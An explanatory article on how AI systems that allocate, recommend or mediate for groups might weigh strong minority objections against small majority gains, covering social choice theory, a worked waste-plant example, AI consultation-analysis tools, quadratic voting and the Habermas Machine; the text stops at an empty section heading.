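# How an AI should weigh strong minority objections against small majority gains in collective decisions

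## Why strong objections from a few are hard to weigh against small gains for many

Groups often have to make a single choice that binds all their members, such as where to build a road or how to divide a budget. Social choice theory studies procedures for turning what each member wants into a group decision. AI systems now help allocate resources, recommend policies and draft common positions for groups whose members disagree. A stakeholder is any person or group whose interests the decision affects, and an objection is a stakeholder's claim that the group should not choose an option because of what it does to them. Some of the hardest decisions involve an option that would bring a small benefit to most stakeholders and a heavy loss to a few, who object strongly.

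Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, illustrate the difficulty with an example from Pearce's *Individual and Social Welfare* (2021). A planner must choose between two options, x and y, for five kindergarten children. Four of the children prefer x and one prefers y, so x looks better. The planner then learns that each of the four would get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth child has a fatal illness, and she would recover under y but die a long and terrifying death under x. Peitler and Schlag think these facts would reverse anyone's choice, even though the children still prefer x by four to one.

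Pearce expected the complaint that the new facts in this example describe the options and add nothing about the children's preferences, so he gave a second version. In it, the messenger reports that the first four children hardly cared and wanted to go back to playing, while the fifth said that x would put her into a crisis from which she would probably never recover. Pearce again leans towards y, but more cautiously, and grants that the example "proves nothing". His caution seems right, because doctors can confirm a fatal illness, whereas a report of strong feeling is weaker evidence of what a person stands to lose.

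### What the AI is doing for the group

How an AI should handle an objection depends partly on its job. Some systems divide resources, such as clinic appointments or grant money, among claimants, and the way they weigh the claims decides who gets what unless a person steps in. Others recommend a policy to a council or board, which can still refuse it. An AI mediator turns a group's opinions into statements its members might endorse. Before anyone votes, it can change the wording to include a minority's complaint or suggest an option nobody had thought of.

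The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two uses of a collective procedure, voting and evaluation. Officials running a vote often can learn only how each voter ranks the options, so it may be reasonable for them to use only those rankings. In evaluation, a planner asks how well people would fare under each option, and the case for using richer information is much stronger. An AI that allocates or recommends is evaluating, even when its input looks like a poll. If it had read the fifth child's medical file and still reported only that x was ahead by four to one, it would be leaving out the most important fact it had.

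### Rankings, utilities and comparisons between people

A ranking lists the options from best to worst for one person but doesn't show how much better one option is than another. Utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for a person, can show this. Suppose one resident gives options A, B and C utilities of 10, 9 and 0, and another gives them 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the options the same way, but the first resident would accept B almost as gladly as A, and the second would not. They differ in intensity, which is how much an outcome matters to a person, as distinct from which outcome they prefer.

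Measuring each person's utility separately does not show whose gain or loss is larger. Multiplying all of one resident's utilities by ten changes neither her ranking of the options nor the proportions between her gains and losses, but it makes her losses look ten times as large relative to her neighbour's. Putting both people on one scale requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain or loss is larger than another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this comparison of units from a comparison of levels, which concerns whether one person is better off than another overall. A third kind, comparison with a zero point, concerns only whether a person's welfare is above or below a fixed line. Weighing a minority's losses against a majority's gains mainly requires a comparison of units.

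People have long disputed whether such comparisons can be sound. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The difficulty depends largely on what utility measures. If it is a private feeling, outsiders have little evidence for comparing it. If it is the satisfaction of desires, an observer could set each person's best option equal to everyone else's best, but then a person content with cheap food counts as no better satisfied than one who is happy only with caviar, which seems unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparing resources, or what people are able to do and be, raises fewer moral problems. An AI can compare losses of sleep, income or mobility more soundly than states of mind.

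Pearce's example makes the sceptical view hard to hold without exceptions, since anyone who would switch to y has compared one child's toy with another child's life. But such a lopsided case doesn't show how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain when the two are closer in size, as they are in most real disputes.

### What majority rule leaves out

The best-known formal argument for majority rule comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a choice between two options. Write each vote as +1 for the first option or −1 for the second. Majority rule adds the votes and picks the first option if the sum is positive, the second if it is negative, and declares a tie if it is zero. May proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

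- Universal domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if voters exchange their votes with one another, the decision stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the decision switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an option and nobody moves away, the decision does not move against that option, and a tie breaks in its favour.

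The reasoning is short when the number of voters is even. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the votes are split equally and every voter switches sides, the totals stay the same, so the decision must stay the same too. But neutrality requires the decision to reverse, so an equal split must produce a tie. Positive responsiveness means that one voter changing sides breaks the tie and that further changes in the same direction cannot undo the result, which gives majority rule.

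A mild preference and a desperate one both count as +1, so the rule cannot distinguish Pearce's fifth child from a child who slightly prefers y. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for majority rule when only the direction of each preference is known, but a weak argument for discarding further information. If the AI also has utilities on a common scale, it could add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the option with the larger total. That procedure would treat people alike, treat options alike and respond to changes in the right direction. A rule that requires two thirds of the votes for change, by contrast, breaks neutrality because it favours the status quo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this may be justified in some cases, as when a jury presumes innocence.

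In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that a person may find majority rule reasonable when both sides care about equally, but intolerable when one option is "only slightly preferred by a bare majority" and a bare minority very strongly prefers the other. Kendall and Carey quote the passage in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968). Dahl doubted that anyone would defend majority rule for every situation. Decisions about where to put a road, a prison or a landfill regularly concentrate the harm on the people who live closest, who may be in the majority on every other question. These decisions make it hard to accept the view of Henry Mayo, another theorist Kendall and Carey cite, that conflicts of the kind Dahl described are artificial and would arise, if at all, with "alienated or permanent" minorities.

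Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, summarise Dahl as holding that a minority should be able to prevail over a majority, but only if the minority really is intense and the majority really is indifferent. Dahl thought no rule could provide this, because intensities are too hard to observe and the cases that qualify are too hard to pick out. He also pointed out that American constitutional rules had other aims. Still, he did not conclude that intensity should be ignored, and held that "we must guess intelligently about such things". An AI that reads every resident's submission may be able to guess better than anyone could from votes alone, but it would still have to decide how strong an objection must be to prevail.

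Kendall and Carey complicate this with a story about two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four have only mild preferences. The fourth, Mr. Smith, is tired, has already listened to chamber music all afternoon, and badly wants to sit and talk. Some theorists would say that Smith should get his way because this is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel. Kendall and Carey refuse to give intense preferences "the green light just because they are intense". They worry instead that a political system that ignores strong feeling loses the willing help of people it needs. This reason for caring about intensity differs from the one in Pearce's example, and the two can favour opposite decisions. A well-organised group may threaten trouble over a small loss, while people who would lose a great deal stay silent. An AI that measures only the likely resistance will favour the organised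 group and overlook the people with more to lose.

### Arrow's theorem and the information in a ranking

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet five conditions together. The method must work for every possible set of individual rankings. It must produce a complete and consistent order, so that if the group ranks x above y and y above z, it also ranks x above z. If everyone prefers x to y, the group must too (the weak Pareto principle). The group's order between x and y must depend only on how individuals order those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). No single person's preferences may always prevail. Majority voting between pairs of options fails the consistency condition. If a third of a group ranks x above y above z, another third ranks y above z above x, and the rest rank z above x above y, then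 two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x.

Pearce points out that rankings already fail to capture intensity when the five children face only two options, which leaves no irrelevant alternatives for the independence condition in Arrow's theorem to exclude. With more options, the condition makes the problem worse because it excludes evidence of intensity. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that if a person ranks a third option between x and y, the gap between x and y is probably wider than if the third option lies outside them.

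The Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each place in a ranking, uses this clue. In one of Maskin's examples, 45% of voters rank x first, z second and y third, while 55% rank y first, x second and z third. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x scores 245 per hundred voters and y scores 210. If the first group moves z to the bottom, y's score rises to 255 and y wins. The first group still prefers x to y, but its ranking now gives less reason to think it prefers x by much. No voter has changed their order of x and y, so Arrow's condition rules out this reversal, which is why Maskin thinks the condition is too strict.

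The number of options a person ranks between two others is only weak evidence of how strongly they prefer one to the other. Amartya Sen, in a passage that Pearce quotes, noted that many options can fall within a small interval of preference and that a large interval may contain none. Whoever draws up the list of options could also make a gap look wider than it is by adding several near-copies of one proposal.

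Peitler and Schlag look for better information by considering options that are conceivable but not available. They add four to Pearce's example. In each, one of the first four children dies and every other child gets 1,001 toys. Once the planner knows how each child would regard that outcome, the planner can see how little an extra toy matters by comparison. Peitler and Schlag infer each child's utilities from preferences over lotteries, and one of the methods they derive rescales the utilities to a common range before adding them, which is a form of relative utilitarianism. Maskin objects to inferring intensity from lotteries because a person's attitude to risk differs from how much they care. He also warns that rules which use utilities directly reward exaggeration even when there are only two options, whereas a voter gains nothing by lying under majority rule in that case.

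If an AI can make at least some comparisons of welfare between people, Arrow's conditions no longer conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a planner can rank options by total welfare if units of welfare are comparable between people, or by the position of the worst-off person if levels are comparable. If only a zero point is comparable, a planner can still count how many people fall below it. These methods can rank options differently, so someone still has to choose between them on ethical grounds.

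### A waste plant for 100 residents

Suppose a town asks an AI system to recommend a plan for a waste plant. Of the 100 residents affected, 75 live far from the main site and 25 live near it. The town can choose one of four plans or make no change. The table shows what each resident would gain or lose under each option, compared with no change.

| Option | Each of the 75 far residents | Each of the 25 near residents |
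|---|---:|---:|
| A: full plant | +8 | −20 |
| B: plant with filters | +6 | −4 |
| C: smaller plant | +4 | +1 |
| D: remote site | +3 | +2 |
| N: no change | 0 | 0 |

A point is worth the same to everyone and equals 100 euros a year when payments are involved. So the full plant benefits each far resident by the equivalent of 800 euros a year and harms each near resident by the equivalent of 2,000.

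Majority rule picks A. All 75 far residents like A best and all 25 near residents like it least, so A beats every other option by 75 to 25. The margin would be the same whether each near resident lost 5 points under A or 200. In moving from B to A, each far resident gains 2 points and each near resident loses 16. This trade-off has the same structure as Pearce's example, but the stakes are lower because nobody dies, and it is less obvious what the AI should recommend.

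The case is simpler than any real one because the gains and losses are given as numbers and a point is worth the same to everyone. How to compare units between people is disputed. In a real town, 100 euros would matter more to a poor household than to a rich one, and the AI would have to estimate each loss from what residents told it and from other evidence. The table also shows only how much people gain or lose, not how well off they are. If the near residents were already the poorest people in town, some would see that as a further reason to spare them, but the figures would not show it.

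Every resident prefers both C and D to no change (N), so by the weak Pareto principle the AI should not recommend N while either is available. The choice among the other plans is harder. Several rules that consider the size of gains and losses, or that let a group block a plan that would harm it, select B, C or D, although some ways of measuring size still favour A. B keeps most of what the far residents would gain from the full plant, with much less harm to their neighbours. C gives up more of that gain but leaves nobody worse off than today, and D does the most for the people living near the main site.

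## Finding out who objects and how strongly

In a real town, the AI would have to work out the gains and losses itself. It would need to find the 25 people who live near the site, ask them questions they could answer, interpret their replies and decide how far to believe them. It could miss an objection at any of these stages, and the objection would be hard to recover later.

### Who answers and who doesn't

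Most public consultations are open to anyone, so respondents select themselves. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a British blog post, warns that analysing responses more accurately does not make the respondents representative. The post also reports a complaint that a few personally affected residents drown out the wider community in planning consultations.

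That complaint would be partly right about the waste plant. The near residents would probably respond more often than the others, so a count of responses would overstate how many people oppose the full plant. But they are also the people with 20 points to lose. A random sample of 20 residents would include about five near residents, enough for a rough idea of how opinion divides. But if one resident had severe asthma, the sample would have a four in five chance of missing that person. The AI therefore needs both a fair count of opinion and a separate search for the worst losses.

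The search for objectors can start from the effects of each plan. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) lists power, legitimacy, the urgency of the claim and the harm a project could do to someone as criteria for recognising them as a stakeholder. The first three come from an older management theory, in which anyone with at least two of those attributes counts as important. A firm might use that test to decide whose complaints it can't ignore. For a decision that could ruin a few people's lives, potential harm alone should be enough to count someone as a stakeholder, since a tenant beside a proposed building site may have no influence and may not yet have heard of the plan.

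The town can then check which addresses within reach of the smell and the lorries have not replied, and visit them. Guessing which groups are missing is a poor substitute. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) tested whether a language model could predict which groups a survey after a hurricane in Florida would under-represent. The correlation between the model's ranking and the actual gaps was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The model correctly placed Hispanic residents among the most under-represented, but it put Black residents first, although their share of the sample was within one percentage point of their share of the population.

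Some systems have a model speak for people who are absent. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool that follows the transcript of a live discussion, names three kinds of people the decision may affect, and raises questions on their behalf. The tool often suggested small business owners and the university staff who would have to carry out a sustainability plan. This seems useful as a prompt to go and ask those people.

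KITA AI, a system from the United Nations University and partners in Singapore and South Africa, builds a whole debate this way. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe three main steps:

1. A language model reads a policy scenario and proposes a list of stakeholders, each with a demographic profile and a set of values. The user can also supply the list.
2. The model-played stakeholders make proposals and attack one another's. An objection has to quote the argument it targets, and it counts as conceded if nobody answers it.
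3. The system reports each position as seen through several value systems, and treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting.

The last two steps suit minority objections well, because a system that must end in consensus has an incentive to play them down. The weakness is in the first step, where a model's guess may decide whose voices are included, even though Mayoral-Macau and colleagues write that "a missing voice cannot be recovered downstream". They give no figures for how closely the model-played stakeholders resemble real ones, and they warn against treating the output as a consultation with the population. A model playing "a resident near the site" would surely mention smell and traffic, but it would have no way to identify the neighbour with asthma.

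A much larger test suggests that such stand-ins are also too agreeable. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on proposed US federal rules and asked five models to comment on 558 of the same proposals. Between 18% and 30% of the models' claims matched one made by a real commenter. Only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of the commenters' claims. Arguments from personal experience made up 0.8% of GPT-5-mini's claims, compared with 5.8% of people's. Telling the models to write as particular kinds of stakeholder helped them reproduce more of the real claims, but mostly because they then made several times as many claims. Newer, more capable models may do better, but they still cannot report facts about someone's life that nobody has told them.

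Some groups, such as future generations and animals, can't say what they object to, so a stand-in may be the only way to represent them. Stanford PACS's *Using AI Voice to Make Collective Decision Making…* (2024) proposes one for both, but neither group can correct the stand-in if it misrepresents them.

### The form of the answer

The question the town asks residents limits what the town can learn from them. The table uses the figures for the waste plant to show how one resident near the plant and one far from it might honestly answer six versions of the question.

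| Question | Near resident | Far resident | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option is best? | D | A | Everything below first place |
| Which options are better than no change? | C, D | A, B, C, D | How bad the rejected ones are |
| Rank the options | D, C, N, B, A | A, B, C, D, N | The size of the gaps |
| Rate each option from 0 to 10 | D gets 10, A gets 0 | A gets 10, N gets 0 | Whether one person's range is wider than another's |
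| What would you pay each year to stop A? | Up to €2,000, if she has it | Nothing | The loss beyond what she can afford |
| What yearly payment would make you accept A? | At least €2,000 | None needed | How far the figure is inflated |

In approval voting, people mark every option they would accept, so the result depends heavily on how good they require an option to be. If everyone approves whatever they prefer to no change, C and D tie with 100 approvals each. If the far residents approve only A and B, those two lead with 75 each, although nobody's interests have changed. A ranking doesn't have this problem, but it shows the near resident's 16-point drop from B to A as one place, the same as her one-point drop from D to C.

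Ratings show the gaps between one person's answers, but they can't be compared directly between people. The near resident's and far resident's stakes look equally large, even though the near resident's ten-point scale covers 22 points of real gain and loss and the far resident's covers only 8.

Money could serve as a common unit for comparing objections, but the two ways of asking for a figure rest on different views of who owes what. If we ask a resident what she would pay to stop a polluting plant, we treat clean air as something she has to buy, and a poor household can't offer money it doesn't have. If we ask what she would accept to allow the plant, we treat the air as already hers. People usually name a higher figure in answer to the second question, partly because their income no longer limits it and partly because they have a reason to hold out for more. So the first question tends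 to understate losses among the poor, and the second tends to overstate losses generally.

People's preferences seem to change little when the ballot format changes. *Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) studied ballots from Aarau in Switzerland, where residents vote on how to spend part of the city's budget. Voters' preferences between pairs of projects were about 97% consistent across formats in which they chose one project, approved several or gave out points. So the town loses little by asking for more detail, provided that people will take the time. It should probably ask for a rating and an account of what would change in the person's life, such as sleep, health or income, which the AI could then check.

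### Whether AI summaries keep rare objections

The AI could pass on 100 written accounts in full, but national consultations can bring in tens of thousands, and officials increasingly rely on software to sort them. The British government's Incubator for AI has built one such tool, called Consult. It first goes through all the responses to a question and drafts a list of common themes, which officials can edit. A language model then assigns each response to one or more of the themes.

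Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injections. Expert reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one, was 0.76. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers compared with each other scored 0.81. The expert reviewers' corrections barely changed the order of themes by frequency, which Makinson and colleagues treat as the main influence on policy.

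The order of themes is the wrong test of whether the tool catches a grave objection from very few people, since such an objection will rank near the bottom however well the tool works. A better test is the use of the label "Other", which is meant for reasons outside the list. Consult applied it 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so the tool had recorded a person who gave a reason as someone who gave none. The gap is partly due to reviewers sometimes using "Other" for general negativity or by mistake. They also said later that most of the missing themes had appeared in a longer list that the tool had condensed, so keeping that list would be an easy improvement.

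The tool reportedly did better on a bigger job, though the human check on its results was limited. Think Digital Partners' *government built ai consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. It agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55% of the time. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, and the Scottish reviewers took a median of 23 seconds, so the experts can't have read most of them. The government has said that it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes tests on a small number of live consultations and a wider release planned for 2027.

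*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures how well AI summaries represent minority opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked each writer whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Language models summarised the opinions, and a separate model rated how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. With every summarising model, opinions from people who thought they were in the minority scored lower than the others, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

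The bias is therefore real but modest on average, and its size is uncertain because the scoring model's judgements correlated only moderately with human ones (about 0.48). An average also can't show whether one serious objection vanished. The researchers separately used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. These also tended to score lower, but they overlapped by less than 10% with the opinions of people who felt they were in the minority, and either set may leave out the people with the most to lose.

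Models can all be accurate on simple questions and still organise a record very differently. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about what food shops must stock if they accept food aid. On 150 comments that people had labelled, all four identified support or opposition correctly about 93% to 96% of the time. But one model sorted the comments into 137 themes on average and another into 237, with very little overlap in the labels, though some of the difference was only in wording. With a fixed list of 17 categories, the deepest disagreements disappeared, but Najera and colleagues think the list only hid them.

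They suggest running several models and having a person review the comments on which the models disagree. In a trial with 40 comments, the human reader often changed a label to one that no model had proposed. That is a good reason to keep a person in the process, though models miss less that is important when the material is simpler. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compares a model's list of issues from seven council meetings with lists by research assistants. The model found 102 of their 133 issues, and most of what it missed was routine procedure.

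Transcription errors can also distort spoken objections before they are summarized. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) notes that speech recognition makes substantially more errors with Black speakers than with White ones. It describes a tool that links each summary to the video so that users can check it. *Traceable by Design* (2026) does something similar with 4,325 responses to a European Union consultation, linking each extracted claim to its source paragraph. These links help only if the summary includes the objection. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) adds that a statement can include a minority's concern and still hide that people disagree.

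For the waste plant, the AI should keep a separate list of the most serious losses, however few people report them, with each person's own words attached. It should also show residents how it has recorded their objections and let them contest errors, because a nearby resident whose asthma was recorded as "concerns about air quality" will notice the mistake sooner than any reviewer. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* calls for the same right to contest a summary.

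### Predicting the preferences of people who don't answer

Some nearby residents won't reply even after a visit, and the AI could try to predict what they would have said. Majumdar and colleagues tested this with more than 50,000 simulated voters, each built from a real voter's background and survey answers. In US national elections, the simulated choices matched the real ones 82.3% of the time. For Aarau's budget, which had many projects to choose from, they matched only about 27% of the time in a survey and 5% in the actual vote. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, all long out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The drop in accuracy from two options to many is more likely to persist, and it matters here because the waste plant decision has five options.

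Predictions of the group's decision were much better than predictions of individual votes, particularly under rules that share the budget in proportion to support. Simulated voters also made up for low turnout better when they replaced the people most likely to abstain than when they replaced people at random. But group predictions are better because errors about individuals cancel out, which does little for a minority with an unusual loss. If the AI overestimates one distant resident's gain from the full plant by a point and underestimates another's by the same amount, the total is still right. The total is wrong if the AI treats the neighbour with asthma as an average neighbour, because no opposite error offsets the loss it has underestimated.

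Accuracy also varies by group. Spangher and colleagues counted how often a model and a real commenter took the same side when both addressed the same point.

| Source of the claims | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Industry, 68% | Labour unions, 61% |
| GPT-5-mini | Government, 65% | Labour unions, 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Government, 68% | Labour unions, 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government, 47% | Labour unions, 26% |
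| Llama 3.1 8B | Government, 68% | Expert organisations, 40% |
| Other human commenters | Individuals, 86% | Advocacy groups, 71% |

Part of the explanation is subject matter. About three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Union positions were unpopular with other commenters too, but the models sided with the unions even less than those commenters did. An AI that filled in missing answers this way would tend to understate the sort of objection that people near a waste plant might raise.

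Starting from a person's own words should work better than starting from a demographic profile. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that reads a participant's survey answers, interviews them briefly and then represents them. For people who don't take part, a prediction can help the town decide whom to visit first, but the town shouldn't use it to skip people the AI expects to be content.

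### When people exaggerate

Suppose everyone does reply, and the AI adds up the points they claim. If they answer honestly, the plant with filters (B) wins. The far residents gain 75 × 6 = 450 points and the near residents lose 25 × 4 = 100, for a total of 350. The smaller plant (C) comes second with 75 × 4 + 25 × 1 = 325.

Each near resident would be 5 points better off under C, so they all have a motive to overstate their loss from B. One resident acting alone would have to claim a loss of more than 29 points to make C win, which is larger than the true loss from even the full plant and would look absurd. If all 25 act together, each needs to claim only a little more than 5. If each claims 6, B's total falls to 300 and C wins. Nobody could easily tell a claim of 6 from an honest one, and the neighbours might agree on it without feeling that they were cheating.

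The far residents can do the same. If each claims to gain 12 points from the full plant instead of the true 8, A's total rises from 100 to 400 and beats B. Once both sides inflate their claims, the result depends on who exaggerates more, and the people who answered honestly lose influence.

Asking for evidence helps with some losses. The AI could compare claims about noise or smell with measurements at similar plants. But if 25 people claim a loss of 6 and the measurements suggest 4, they may be telling the truth because their street is unusual. Proof is also hardest to collect for people with little time or money. A narrow scale limits exaggeration, but it limits honest reports of extreme loss equally. The other approach is to require people to give something up when they make a strong claim.

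### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, people buy votes with a budget of credits, and n votes on one question cost n² credits. Each extra vote therefore costs more than the last. The first costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7.

A sensible voter keeps buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth. If each vote has the same small chance p of changing the result, and winning is worth v credits to the voter, then n votes bring an expected benefit of p × v × n and cost n² credits. The difference is largest when n = pv/2, so a person with twice as much at stake buys twice as many votes. If every vote had the same price, anyone who found the first vote worth buying would keep buying until their credits ran out, and a few people with intense preferences could control the result. If the price rose much faster than the square, almost everyone would stop at one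 vote, as under majority rule.

If votes are proportional to what each resident has at stake between A and B, the far residents cast 75 × 2 = 150 votes for A and the near residents cast 25 × 16 = 400 for B, so B wins instead of A, the winner under majority rule.

This result depends on residents having other uses for their credits. If the town gives everyone 100 credits for this decision alone, nobody has a reason to save any. Every resident buys ten votes and A wins by 750 to 250, which makes the method equivalent to majority rule. The town would have to put the plant on a ballot with other questions that the far residents care about. If they then spent 4 credits each on the plant, for two votes, and the near residents spent all 100, B would win by 250 to 150.

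Groups have used the method mainly to set priorities. In April 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives gave each member 100 tokens to spread over 107 possible bills. An equal pay bill came first with 60 votes, and no member spent everything on one bill. Judges in a Taiwanese government hackathon each had 99 points to spend. At a congress of the Volt party in Leipzig, most members cast two or three votes on education while a smaller group cast five to seven, a difference that a show of hands would have hidden. People can evidently use the system, but none of these votes was about whether to impose a heavy loss on a few of the voters.

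Casella and Sanchez surveyed California residents about four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot, then simulated many elections from the answers. Quadratic voting let minorities win some contests and produced higher average welfare than majority rule, though some minority victories lowered welfare. Storable votes, which people can save for the decisions they care about most, also did better than majority rule.

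Collusion is an obvious worry, because the same number of votes takes fewer credits when more people cast them. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, while ten people casting one vote each need only 10 credits in total. An organised group can trade favours across questions, and anyone who can register under false names gains even more. Defenders reply that ordinary elections are about as sensitive to collusion.

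Unequal wealth matters if the credits are real money. Suppose the far residents are rich enough that a euro means only a third as much to them as to the near residents. They will buy three times as many votes, and A will beat B by 450 votes to 400. Giving everyone the same number of artificial credits avoids this, and most critics of the cash version find it more acceptable. But a resident with several serious problems on one ballot then has to split her credits among them.

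### Bots and AI-written comments

Anyone who counts responses needs to know that each comes from a different, real person. In October 2023 the British health department consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping and received 118,756 responses. It classed 90,835 (76%) as coming from bots, a figure that also appears in the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Black (2026) notes in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* that 79.6% of the remaining responses supported the plans. If the department had counted every response, support would have been below 20%.

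The department excluded the flagged responses and the ban went ahead. Every flagged response contained only ticked boxes and no written text, which a simple script could have produced, although press reports mentioned AI bots. The researchers who studied the case could not check the department's classification or find out who was responsible. This uncertainty matters for minorities as well as for the department, because a real campaign among people with a shared grievance can also produce thousands of identical answers.

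Written comments need other defences. Spangher and colleagues group nearly identical texts before analysing them, because organised campaigns hand out templates. A 2017 US proceeding on internet regulation drew about 25 million comments, many from such campaigns. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies group comments by the objection they raise, answer each objection once and flag near-copies a single organisation has produced with AI. This keeps a rare argument from being overlooked among copies of a common one, but it doesn't show how many people are behind each argument. Matching similar texts will also become less effective, because a language model can easily write the same complaint in a thousand different ways.

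Trying to detect AI-written prose would be a mistake, because a resident who writes poorly or in a second language may have good reason to use AI help. It is more reliable to check that each response comes from a resident. With only 100 residents affected, the town could post a one-time code to every adult at each address and accept one response per code, whether or not AI helped write it. This would stop outsiders from inflating the count, though someone would still need to visit any lodger missing from the address list.

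## Using AI mediation to look for options that fewer people oppose

Once a town knows who objects to a plan and why, it can try to change the plan before anyone votes. Better filters may resolve an objection to a plant's smell, and a different route may resolve one to its lorries. Human mediators often meet each side privately and then draft a proposal that everyone might accept. Researchers have begun to test language models in the same role.

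The best-known AI mediation system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The machine drafts statements of a group's shared opinion, but it does not design policies or work out who would pay for them, which limits what it could do for the waste plant.

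### How the Habermas Machine works

People take part in small groups, usually of five, and never talk to one another directly. They consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Every member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts a number of candidate statements, for example 32, that might express the group's common ground.
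3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging from that member's written opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a few candidates to show the group.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Every member writes a private critique of the winner.
7. The first model drafts revised statements using the opinions, the critiques and the earlier winner. The machine again selects some of them by predicted rankings, and the members rank those.
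8. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The machine thus runs a simulated election before the real one, which a chatbot that simply summarised the opinions would not do. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a review by many of the same researchers, credits this simulated election with most of the machine's success.

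The simulated election also creates a risk for minorities. If the second model misunderstands someone who writes in a second language or holds an unusual view, it may discard the statement that person would have liked best, and nobody in the group will see it. The drafting model could also fail to write such a statement, because the only safeguard on variety was a check against exact duplicates. The 2026 review suggests showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct them.

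### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

The Habermas Machine combines rankings of statements using the Schulze rule, a voting method that compares the statements in pairs. Statement X beats statement Y if more people rank X above Y than Y above X, and the strength of the win is the number of people who prefer X. A statement that beats all the others wins.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others because the wins form a cycle. The rule then compares chains of wins. For example, if X beats Y and Y beats Z, those two wins form a chain from X to Z. A chain's strength is that of its weakest win. X ranks above Z if the strongest chain from X to Z is stronger than the strongest chain from Z to X.

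Suppose 40 people rank three statements X, Y, Z, another 35 rank them Y, Z, X, and the remaining 25 rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 65 to 35, Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 60 to 40. X finishes ahead of Z because the chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 65, while Z's direct win over X has a strength of 60. X also finishes ahead of Y, and so wins overall, because its direct win over Y has a strength of 65, while the chain from Y through Z to X has a strength of 60.

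The rule suits a language model because near-copies of a statement do not split its vote. A model that drafts 32 candidates will often produce several versions of the same idea, and under a simpler rule those could split the vote and let a less popular idea win.

But the Schulze rule gives little protection to an outvoted minority. If the 100 residents ranked the five options for the waste plant, it would choose the full plant (A), as majority rule does, because both ignore how strongly people feel. A compromise can win only if enough far residents rank it above A, their own favourite. They might do so when judging which paragraph best sums up the group's opinion, but they have less reason to when the result decides what the town will build.

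According to the 2026 review, designers could replace the Schulze rule with one that gives minorities more influence. A 2022 predecessor of the machine used predicted strength of agreement instead of rankings. That method requires comparing how strongly different people agree, and it rewards exaggeration.

### What the 2024 experiments found

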